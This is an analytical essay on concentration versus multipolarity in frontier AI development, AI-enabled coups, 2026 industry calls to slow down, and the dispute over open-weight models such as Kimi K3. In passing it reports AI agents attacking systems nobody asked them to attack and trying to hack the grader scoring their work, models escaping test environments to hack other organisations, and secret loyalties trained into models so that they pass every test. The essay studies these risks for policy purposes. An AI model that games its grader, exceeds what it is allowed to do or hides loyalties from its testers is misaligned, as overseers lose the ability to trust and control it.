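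Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over ten years.

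The number of users matters a great deal. If one person in ten million would use such a technology to kill as many people as possible, a billion users would include about a hundred such people, while the leaders of three companies would very probably include none. The hypothesis is therefore an argument against giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities, but it has much less bearing on whether one company or three should have them.

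Having several projects still widens access, because competing companies have a reason to sell better products to more people, sooner and at lower prices. Forethought counts this as a benefit, since it gives the rest of the world some power of its own. By Bostrom's argument, wider access is a drawback when a capability makes attack much easier than defence. People who disagree about whether to have one project or several may really be disagreeing about whether wider access is good.

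Having more projects may also raise the risk that one of them builds an AI system that can't be controlled. If such systems are possible, three developers that each build a new system every few months are more likely to produce one than a single developer working at the same pace. How much more likely depends on how different their methods are, because three companies that train their models in nearly the same way will probably end up with similar systems.

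Bostrom warns that central control is dangerous too, because the surveillance and global enforcement that could contain a "black ball" (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it) might help a tyranny last.

### What one project could do to everyone else

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its holder power over everyone else and corrupts even people who mean well. The essay is deliberately one-sided, because Cotton-Barratt thinks people with a chance to gain power will see the benefits without help.

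Cotton-Barratt argues that power corrupts by insulating people from social pressure. People, companies and countries behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't, and over time this pressure shapes what they want as well as what they do. Someone with enough power no longer feels it. Subordinates also hide bad news from them, and the people most willing to do wrong to gain power are the most likely to get it. Even under a kind ruler, everyone else would live at the ruler's mercy, which Cotton-Barratt considers bad in itself.

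If there were several projects, each would still face pressure from rivals and customers, who could punish it for behaving badly. Customers with strong AI could also demand evidence that the systems they buy aren't secretly loyal to the developer. This is a reasonable account of how power gets abused, but it relies on an analogy with human societies, which have many members. Cotton-Barratt admits that having three projects might still be a lot of centralisation, and that a few projects could collude.

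*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technology, adds some more practical dangers of having a single project. One organisation would probably test its systems less thoroughly than many competing ones, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to get through. If other nuclear powers believed that one project was about to dominate the world, they might attack before it could. The essay also lists dangers of having many projects, including widespread biological and cyber weapons, and says the two sets of dangers are hard to compare, but it claims that centralised rule has historically gone together with totalitarianism. This is some evidence against a single project, although the record comes from governments that depended on millions of human officials and soldiers.

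Very few people could end up in charge even without a merger. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

### Seizing power with few helpers

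Anyone who wants to seize a country needs help from officials and soldiers, who can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because special forces would not storm the parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper of 2025, that AI could remove this protection. They describe three ways it might happen:

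1. A head of state or a general replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person. The systems could do the work of police, civil servants or soldiers, and would not desert.
2. The leaders of an AI project train a secret loyalty into its models. The models pass every test, the armed forces install them, and they later act for the people who planted the loyalty.
3. A few people keep the strongest AI to themselves. They use it to plan strategy, persuade the public, design weapons and break into computers, and so build up power until they can stage a coup.

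An invented example shows how much protection could be lost if AI replaced the people a coup depends on. If a coup needs the help of 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real refusals aren't independent, because people tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the first figure is probably too low. Even so, replacing people with AI that cannot refuse raises the chance that a coup gets all the help it needs.

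A single project would make it easier for a small group to concentrate power. With no rival selling equally capable systems to the public, the group could keep the best ones to itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a secret loyalty in an AI system. Forethought also expects a single project to work much more closely with the US government, because a president has limited time and can integrate one project more thoroughly than five. The company and the state would then be less able to check each other.

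Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, that developers share their strongest systems with more than one outside group, and that auditors look for secret loyalties. Buying from several suppliers is possible only if several projects exist. It helps less against a head of state, who could order three suppliers to make their systems obedient almost as easily as one. Against that danger, rules about whom a military AI obeys probably matter more than how many companies build it.

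### The trade-off in numbers

Adding projects makes it less likely that all of them are captured but more likely that at least one causes grave misuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each project independently has a 10% chance of capture and a 10% chance of causing grave misuse. With n projects, the chance that all are captured is 0.1ⁿ, and the chance that at least one causes grave misuse is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If there is also a 5% chance of a common cause, such as a government taking command of every project at once, the chance that all are captured rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

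| Projects | All captured, no common cause | All captured, with a 5% common cause | At least one grave misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

Without a common cause of capture, going from one project to three almost eliminates the risk that all are captured but nearly triples the risk of misuse. As before, a common cause keeps the chance of total capture at 5% or more, however many projects there are. In that case, the second project provides most of the available protection. Each project after the third adds misuse risk but hardly any protection from capture.

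Without the common cause, having three projects instead of one lowers the chance of total capture by 9.9 percentage points but raises the chance of a grave misuse by 17.1. Three projects are therefore better if total capture is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a grave misuse. Including the common cause raises this threshold only to 1.8, because a government could take command of a single project too. If the single project's 10% risk already includes that possibility, the threshold is about 3.4.

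A 5% chance of one government commanding every project isn't far-fetched, given how quickly Anthropic had to obey an order in June 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six leading American companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement may well be useful, and nothing in it amounts to capture, but it does mean that all six companies have the same government to please.

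### When the calculation misleads

The calculation assumes that a captor must take control of every project. If one project is far ahead of the others, capturing that one may be enough, and the chance is then 10% however many weaker rivals exist. If capturing any one of the three is enough, the chance is 27%, which is higher than with a single project. AI that helps to build better AI could create such a lead, because a small advantage would grow by itself. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of safety from capture unless they are close to each other in strength.

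It also assumes that rivals do nothing about each other's misuse, but they might patch software before an attack, trace the attacker or help the victims. Three projects would carry no more misuse risk than one only if they stopped about two thirds of each other's misuse. That seems achievable for some kinds of cyberattack but very hard for an engineered disease.

The 10% figures would change with the number of projects. Racing might make each of several projects more careless, which would raise both of its risks. A single project would attract more determined attempts to seize it or spy on it, and it would have no competitor trying to expose its faults. Forethought also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts that risk at 50%, and thinks one project would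 be more careful, could accept all of Forethought's reasoning about power and still favour merging the projects.

### Whether a merger is coming anyway

Some supporters of a merger consider it inevitable and want to start early so that it is designed well. One of their arguments is that the cost of training limits how many projects can survive. If training AGI costs C and the whole market brings in R, n equal projects can cover their costs only while R/n is at least C, so the market has room for at most R/C of them. That number falls as training gets more expensive, but Forethought points out that two projects can survive as long as revenue is more than double the cost. This is slightly too generous, because two companies that compete on price will together earn less than a monopoly would. Antitrust law, on the other hand, discourages a merger.

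Another argument is that the leading company will eventually pull so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Forethought takes this seriously and suggests ways to limit the lead. A government could make the company sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Supporters also expect national security concerns to force the government to take over AI development, though governments already get weapons from private contractors without owning them.

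The market has narrowed since Forethought wrote. In a September 2026 post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who had defended the June order, described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly at the frontier. That still leaves two companies, and by the calculation above, adding a second matters more than adding any later one. But their lead over everyone else also makes an agreement between them much more powerful.

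### Designs in between

Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. A merged project could be limited to training and testing the basic models, while many private companies adapt them and sell access, giving customers a choice of suppliers. Cotton-Barratt worries that, under the same design, whoever grants the licences could favour one company or cut off another. Forethought doubts that anything would make a project keep to such limits once it had become very powerful. Without competitors to force it to keep selling, a monopoly could stop whenever its managers or the government changed the policy.

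Several governments could also run one project together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries develop advanced AI jointly, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores what the best international project would look like. Joint control looks attractive under the invented numbers. If three governments each have a 10% chance of being captured, and controlling the project takes two of three votes, the chance that the project is captured is 2.8%. The misuse risk stays at 10%, the same as for a single national project.

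But votes only control the project if every government respects them. If all the data centres are in one country, its government can send in the police to seize them, so anyone who captures that government also controls the project. The chance of capture is then about 11%, slightly higher than with no partners. An international project would therefore need to distribute its hardware, or the keys to its weights, as carefully as its votes. Cotton-Barratt adds that a coalition of governments would still lack legitimacy unless their citizens had accepted the project, and AI may advance too quickly for that to happen in time.

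Forethought also suggests keeping the companies separate but requiring them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. In 2026 the heads of those companies began asking for something similar.

### The 2026 calls to pace development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

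Dario Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the general direction, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

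Governments were less keen. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Amodei had given Chinese readers some grounds for suspicion. According to Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports keeping advanced chips from China.

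The companies appealed again on 30 November. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or release. OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for each company to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the September appeal had produced no new laws in eleven weeks.

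These plans aim to let the companies slow down together, which is the main benefit of a merger, while keeping them separate. They would also make the companies less independent. A single agency that could halt training everywhere would control the pace of the whole industry, even if it never handled a model itself. And an agreement among companies to limit how fast they develop AI would be close to the collusion Cotton-Barratt worried about, though he might well support its purpose.

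### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. The column argues that Amodei wants the same for AI. Its reasons are that audits are much harder for a start-up to afford than for a large company, and that Amodei asked the government to help competitors discuss how fast each would move.

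Sacks made a simpler objection in September, that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission if they thought their unreleased models were too dangerous. He was right about short delays. OpenAI had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and Anthropic later put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that waits a year alone lets its rival take the lead. Sacks told the two companies to agree with each other not to build superintelligence, but in the same post he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. Antitrust law exists to prevent dominant firms from agreeing to hold back a product, whatever their motive, so Amodei had a fair reason to want the government involved.

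In November Sacks wrote that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a good argument against applying the rules to everyone. A law could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

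The speed limit is poorly suited to protecting a monopoly. Townhall puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a rule that made only the leaders wait two or three months between models would help Meta catch up. An approval process that requires a large legal department would make it harder for competitors to catch up. Whether the plan favours the companies that proposed it therefore depends heavily on which parts Congress keeps.

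The choice of evaluators also matters. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator. Sacks replied that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Even if he is wrong about METR, a company that picks its own evaluators can avoid the ones it expects to be harsh. A law could have a public agency appoint and pay the evaluators instead, but companies would then have an incentive to influence who runs the agency.

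## Open-weight models and the 2026 dispute over Kimi K3

Whether the West has one AI project or several, developers decide who may use their models unless they publish the weights. In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Officials in Washington then spent weeks debating how to keep American companies from using it. They couldn't recall the model, so they discussed acting against the companies that make and host it.

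### What publishing weights spreads

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's knowledge, study how it works, and train it further on their own data. The developer can't undo this, because copies would remain online, as *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out.

Running a large model still takes a lot of hardware. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 20 of them to run. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Smaller models reach far more people but are weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best model that fits on one server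 was ten points below the top, and the best for a single graphics chip was 23 points below. Even much simpler models can be useful. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a phone with no signal to diagnose diseased cassava leaves.

Publishing weights doesn't give anyone the means to make the next model. Most Chinese developers withhold their training data, the software that prepares it and their training code, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that developers can release more by publishing the weights, data and code of its national model.

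The missing training data also makes models harder to check. Someone with the weights can test a model as often as they like, but can't search the data for signs that the developer planted a secret loyalty.

Money and chips are harder to share than data. David Widder and his co-authors, quoted in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026), think the scarcity of computing power "undermines any claims to democratization" on behalf of open models. That goes a little too far, because a hospital that runs K3 on its own machines is independent of Moonshot and would remain so if Moonshot closed. But the hospital has no say in whether there will be a Kimi K4, or whether Moonshot will publish it.

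Developers sometimes change their minds about publishing model weights. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and began publishing weights only after that model attracted little interest. Alibaba, which had built a large following with its open Qwen models, kept its strongest model closed in 2026.

### How far open models lag behind

On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. Mozilla also shows an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks differently, the best open model was five points behind. The gap on that index has averaged eight points, or about four months of progress.

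Mozilla made its own estimate of the gap between open and closed models, using tests by METR, the evaluator that Amodei and Sacks disagreed about. METR measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For closed models this length has doubled every 5.5 months, and open models reach the same length about 4.4 months later. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long at any given time.

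Open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because a developer that learns from its rivals' models can close a gap more easily than it can take the lead, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for the best closed model, and it entered at the top of a ranking of website code based on blind votes by developers. But in a comparison of professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 63% of the time. Many of these results come from the companies that sell the models, so small differences don't mean much.

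In a survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. In August, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI traffic, but its figures suggest that users of open models may have several suppliers to choose from and still depend on one government, because most of those suppliers answer to Beijing.

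### The accusations against Moonshot

Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights later that month. American technology shares fell after the launch. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and of using more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on Fable's answers. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he described an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

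Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. The dates give this denial some support. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been public for only about eighteen days in all when Moonshot launched K3. Eighteen days is long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but Fable can't have contributed much to the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

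Later reports make it more likely that Moonshot uses distillation in general. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. An unnamed source told Reuters in November that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Nobody has shown publicly how much of K3's ability came from other companies' models.

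If open models stay close to the frontier partly by learning from closed ones, the developers of the closed models also have some control over the open ones. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic, by its own measure, cut the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it closed tens of thousands of accounts. One of Reuters' sources said such defences had helped delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5.

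### What Washington considered

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of sanctions on the day of Kratsios' accusation. He, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

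Some officials preferred to discourage companies from using Chinese models rather than ban them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes plans for security warnings, purchasing rules, and an executive order that would make American hosts of Chinese models liable for security problems. Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, had similarly predicted that officials would create enough legal risk to deter regulated businesses, but not so much that the big cloud companies dropped the models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

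The industry quickly pushed back. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, and over two dozen companies signed it, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, so it gains when more companies can run them. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied for restrictions on Chinese rivals, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI signing the letter.

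Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He did want tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would slow Chinese developers, so the Times report and Amodei's denial can both be true.

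The administration backed off and turned to making American open models more competitive. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the government's new voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards, so the exemption seems the wrong way round, but the practical loss was smaller than it sounds because a Chinese company had little reason to volunteer and officials can test published weights without asking anyone. The American and British governments did examine K3, and Webster reports that their analysis found recent Chinese models significantly behind in hacking ability.

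No blacklisting had followed by mid-October, according to Zhou, but Congress was considering narrower measures. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon and would also cover models adapted or distilled from Chinese ones. If passed, the measures would affect many companies that sell to the government but leave everyone else free to run K3.

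### Cloud hosts and download sites

Most users don't own the 20 H100s needed to run K3, so they reach it through a cloud company. Moonshot's licence lets companies run the model internally for free, but a company that sells access to it and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, note that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that limit. Moonshot probably gets a share of the revenue under these agreements.

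Those agreements, under which Moonshot charges the companies that host K3, also make the model easier for the US government to restrict than one released without conditions. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of information, which is exempt from some of the government's powers. A contract with Moonshot, however, is clearly a transaction. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American cloud companies would have to end their agreements with it. The Commerce Department has a separate power to block technology deals with companies from rival states.

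If American cloud providers dropped K3, anyone with enough hardware could still run it, and customers of foreign hosts could still use it. Small businesses would find it much harder to use. The ban would therefore mainly hurt the people who gain most from having a choice of suppliers, while a foreign intelligence service could keep using the model.

Download sites have less power. Hugging Face, an American company, hosts K3's weights, and the government could try to make it remove them. Anyone who already had a copy could still upload it to another site or share it directly. But removal would make the model harder to find, and users might not know whether a copy from an unfamiliar site was genuine. They could check it against a digital fingerprint of the original files if they got the fingerprint from someone they trusted.

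A download site matters much more before a model has spread. If Hugging Face removed a new model within minutes, few people would have a copy, and those who did would need somewhere else to share it.

### Chips for the next model

The US government has had more success restricting access to chips than restricting downloads of open-weight models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more advanced American computing power than roughly the equivalent of 750 H100s. Moonshot reportedly has an agreement with Alibaba for about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each chip were as powerful as five H100s, the agreement would provide only about 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025.

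Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas suppliers. A source told Reuters that the company's major releases could come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all overseas access, and that K4 might slip to the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. In guidance on 1 December, the department gave some operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and said it would judge requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule's full effect therefore depends on those decisions.

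Chip shortages have also encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights. Moonshot had so little spare computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new customers after K3's launch. Once the weights were published, other companies could serve the model on their own chips.

Stricter controls could reduce this dependence in the long run. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the gap with American models to widen at first, but that Chinese developers might become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The Chinese government would then have more control over their chip supply.

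### Beijing's limits on exports

In early July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including open ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, two of whom said the limits might apply only to future models. Moonshot published K3's weights anyway, and in a speech on 17 July Xi Jinping encouraged open source while calling for AI to remain secure and controllable.

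The report turned out to be largely right. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of large models. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the rules:

- training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

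No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four had passed the second threshold, including K3. Developers could avoid the second threshold by building smaller models. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The top-ten test is much harder to plan for, because rankings differ and the draft doesn't specify which one to use.

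The draft doesn't ban open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, so K3 stays available, and the ministry promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. One reason the ministry gave was misuse, particularly of AI that can write and alter malicious code by itself, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

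Even an automatic licence gives the ministry a record of planned exports and a chance to block them. The ministry began requiring companies to register such exports immediately, before the rules were final. Public consultation ran until 15 November. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, but isn't doing so.

Webster notes that Beijing could always have stopped these releases, so the new rules mostly make an existing power easier to use. He doubts that officials would use it out of fear of dissidents, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks they might in response to a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests. If they did, users everywhere would keep the models they had but could lose their main source of new ones within a single release cycle. American open models would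 then matter much more, which is a good argument for having them even if Chinese ones are better today.

### Misuse of published weights

Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the classifiers and monitoring that a host would use. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove this behaviour at a small fraction of the cost of building the model.

Before publishing a model's weights, developers can test how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained one to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and in biology it was at most slightly more capable than other open models. These results were a reasonable argument for publishing gpt-oss, but they are weak evidence about K3, which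 is far stronger.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of a small model's training data. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, much longer than models whose makers had added safeguards afterwards. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering does less to stop an expert who already has the right documents. Filtering also seems less suited to preventing hacking, because much of the knowledge a hacker needs is ordinary programming.

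Supporters of open weights reply that defenders gain the same abilities. Hugging Face used open models to fix vulnerabilities during a security incident in 2026, and has said that they can outperform commercial ones at this work. It hosts open models and so has an interest in the claim, but the claim is plausible because a commercial model's safeguards can block a defender's requests along with an attacker's. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, blocked some ordinary debugging.

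Closed models have caused harm as well. In the weeks before August, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The companies could at least shut those models down, which nobody could do with every copy of an open-weight model.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some protection. If an open model matches today's best closed one in about four months, companies with access to the closed model have that long to fix the software flaws it can find. That is plenty of time for a cloud company that updates its software every day, but far too little for a hospital with old equipment that nobody has updated in years. Amodei worries most about engineered biological viruses, against which he thinks defence would take years even in the best case.

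The evidence so far supports publishing models whose dangerous abilities are no greater than those already available, but not promising to publish every future model. Amodei wants publication to depend on tests before release, and admits that the tests would have to be global, with China taking part. Otherwise, strict American tests would mainly determine which country's open models people download.

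### Zuckerberg's essay and the replies

On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay in favour of distributing advanced AI widely. He argues that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be good for everyone. He thinks safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people have AI systems that pursue their own goals and keep each other in check. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He also expects software to become more secure if everyone has AI that can find its flaws.

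Both examples assume that equal tools cancel out. That may be true in court, where both sides argue before the same judge under the same rules, but an attacker with a virus doesn't have to persuade a judge. Zuckerberg accepts that defenders need an advantage, and expects them to have one because they will have more computing power to run the same models. That is true of governments and large companies, but not of the hospital with old equipment.

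He is more cautious about biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious harm with them. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples appear. This plan is sensible for a model that Meta hosts, but if the weights are published, the first harmful example could come from a model that thousands of people already have.

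Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer the same day and promised to publish a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes them as the largest American open models. They could make users less dependent on China, though Meta did not release everything that went into Glimmer.

Many critics of Meta agreed with the essay. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) called open-source AI vital for preventing a future where oligarchs control everything, and said the group had worked to destroy Meta's business model. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) argues that Meta supports openness when it is behind and loses interest once it catches up. Meta promised to connect Threads, its rival to Twitter, to an open network of social media sites, then let the work stall as Threads grew. Its AI policy has shifted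 similarly. Meta published its Llama models, switched to the closed Muse Spark after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and has now returned to publishing some of its models.

The essay's policies would also help Meta. Platformer points out that Zuckerberg wants to keep chip export controls, which hold back the Chinese companies whose open models compete with Meta's, and to protect distillation, which would let Meta learn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Someone who wanted power spread as widely as possible would find the export controls harder to support than the protection of distillation.

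Zuckerberg offers one limit on his own power. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for new models and check whether each release meets them. But the essay acknowledges that he controls Meta, so he would have the most say over whether the directors checking him keep their seats.

Goodman makes a stronger objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The personal AI that Zuckerberg wants for billions of people would run in data centres that Meta and a few other companies own. Those companies would decide how much computing power each person gets and at what price. Zuckerberg worries about governments having too much power over individuals, but offers little more than assurances about companies having it.

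None of this affects models Meta has already published, but Meta's reliability matters for the next model and for the computing power to run it. Goodman suggests treating large cloud companies somewhat like railways or telephone companies, which have to serve all customers on fair terms. Such a rule could stop a cloud company from turning away a competitor's open model, but it wouldn't protect the model if a government ordered every cloud company to drop it.

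## Covenant-72B: training a model over the internet

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but users depend on its developer to release the next one. Some people hope to end that dependence by pooling their computers over the internet to train models together. The largest run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the start-up Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. The company later left Bittensor. Participants didn't need anyone's approval to join the run, but Covenant AI expected each to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

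### Why training usually needs fast links

Developers train a language model in small steps. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) throughout a batch of text, and the software computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter. Developers can split this work by giving each machine a full copy of the model and part of the batch. The machines average their gradients at every step, which keeps the copies identical.

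A gradient has one number for each parameter, so every machine has to send a message about as large as the model. Data centres have special networks that carry hundreds of gigabits per second for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, thousands of times slower. At that speed, DeepSeek's V3 model, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train, because each of its 235,000 updates would take eight days to transfer.

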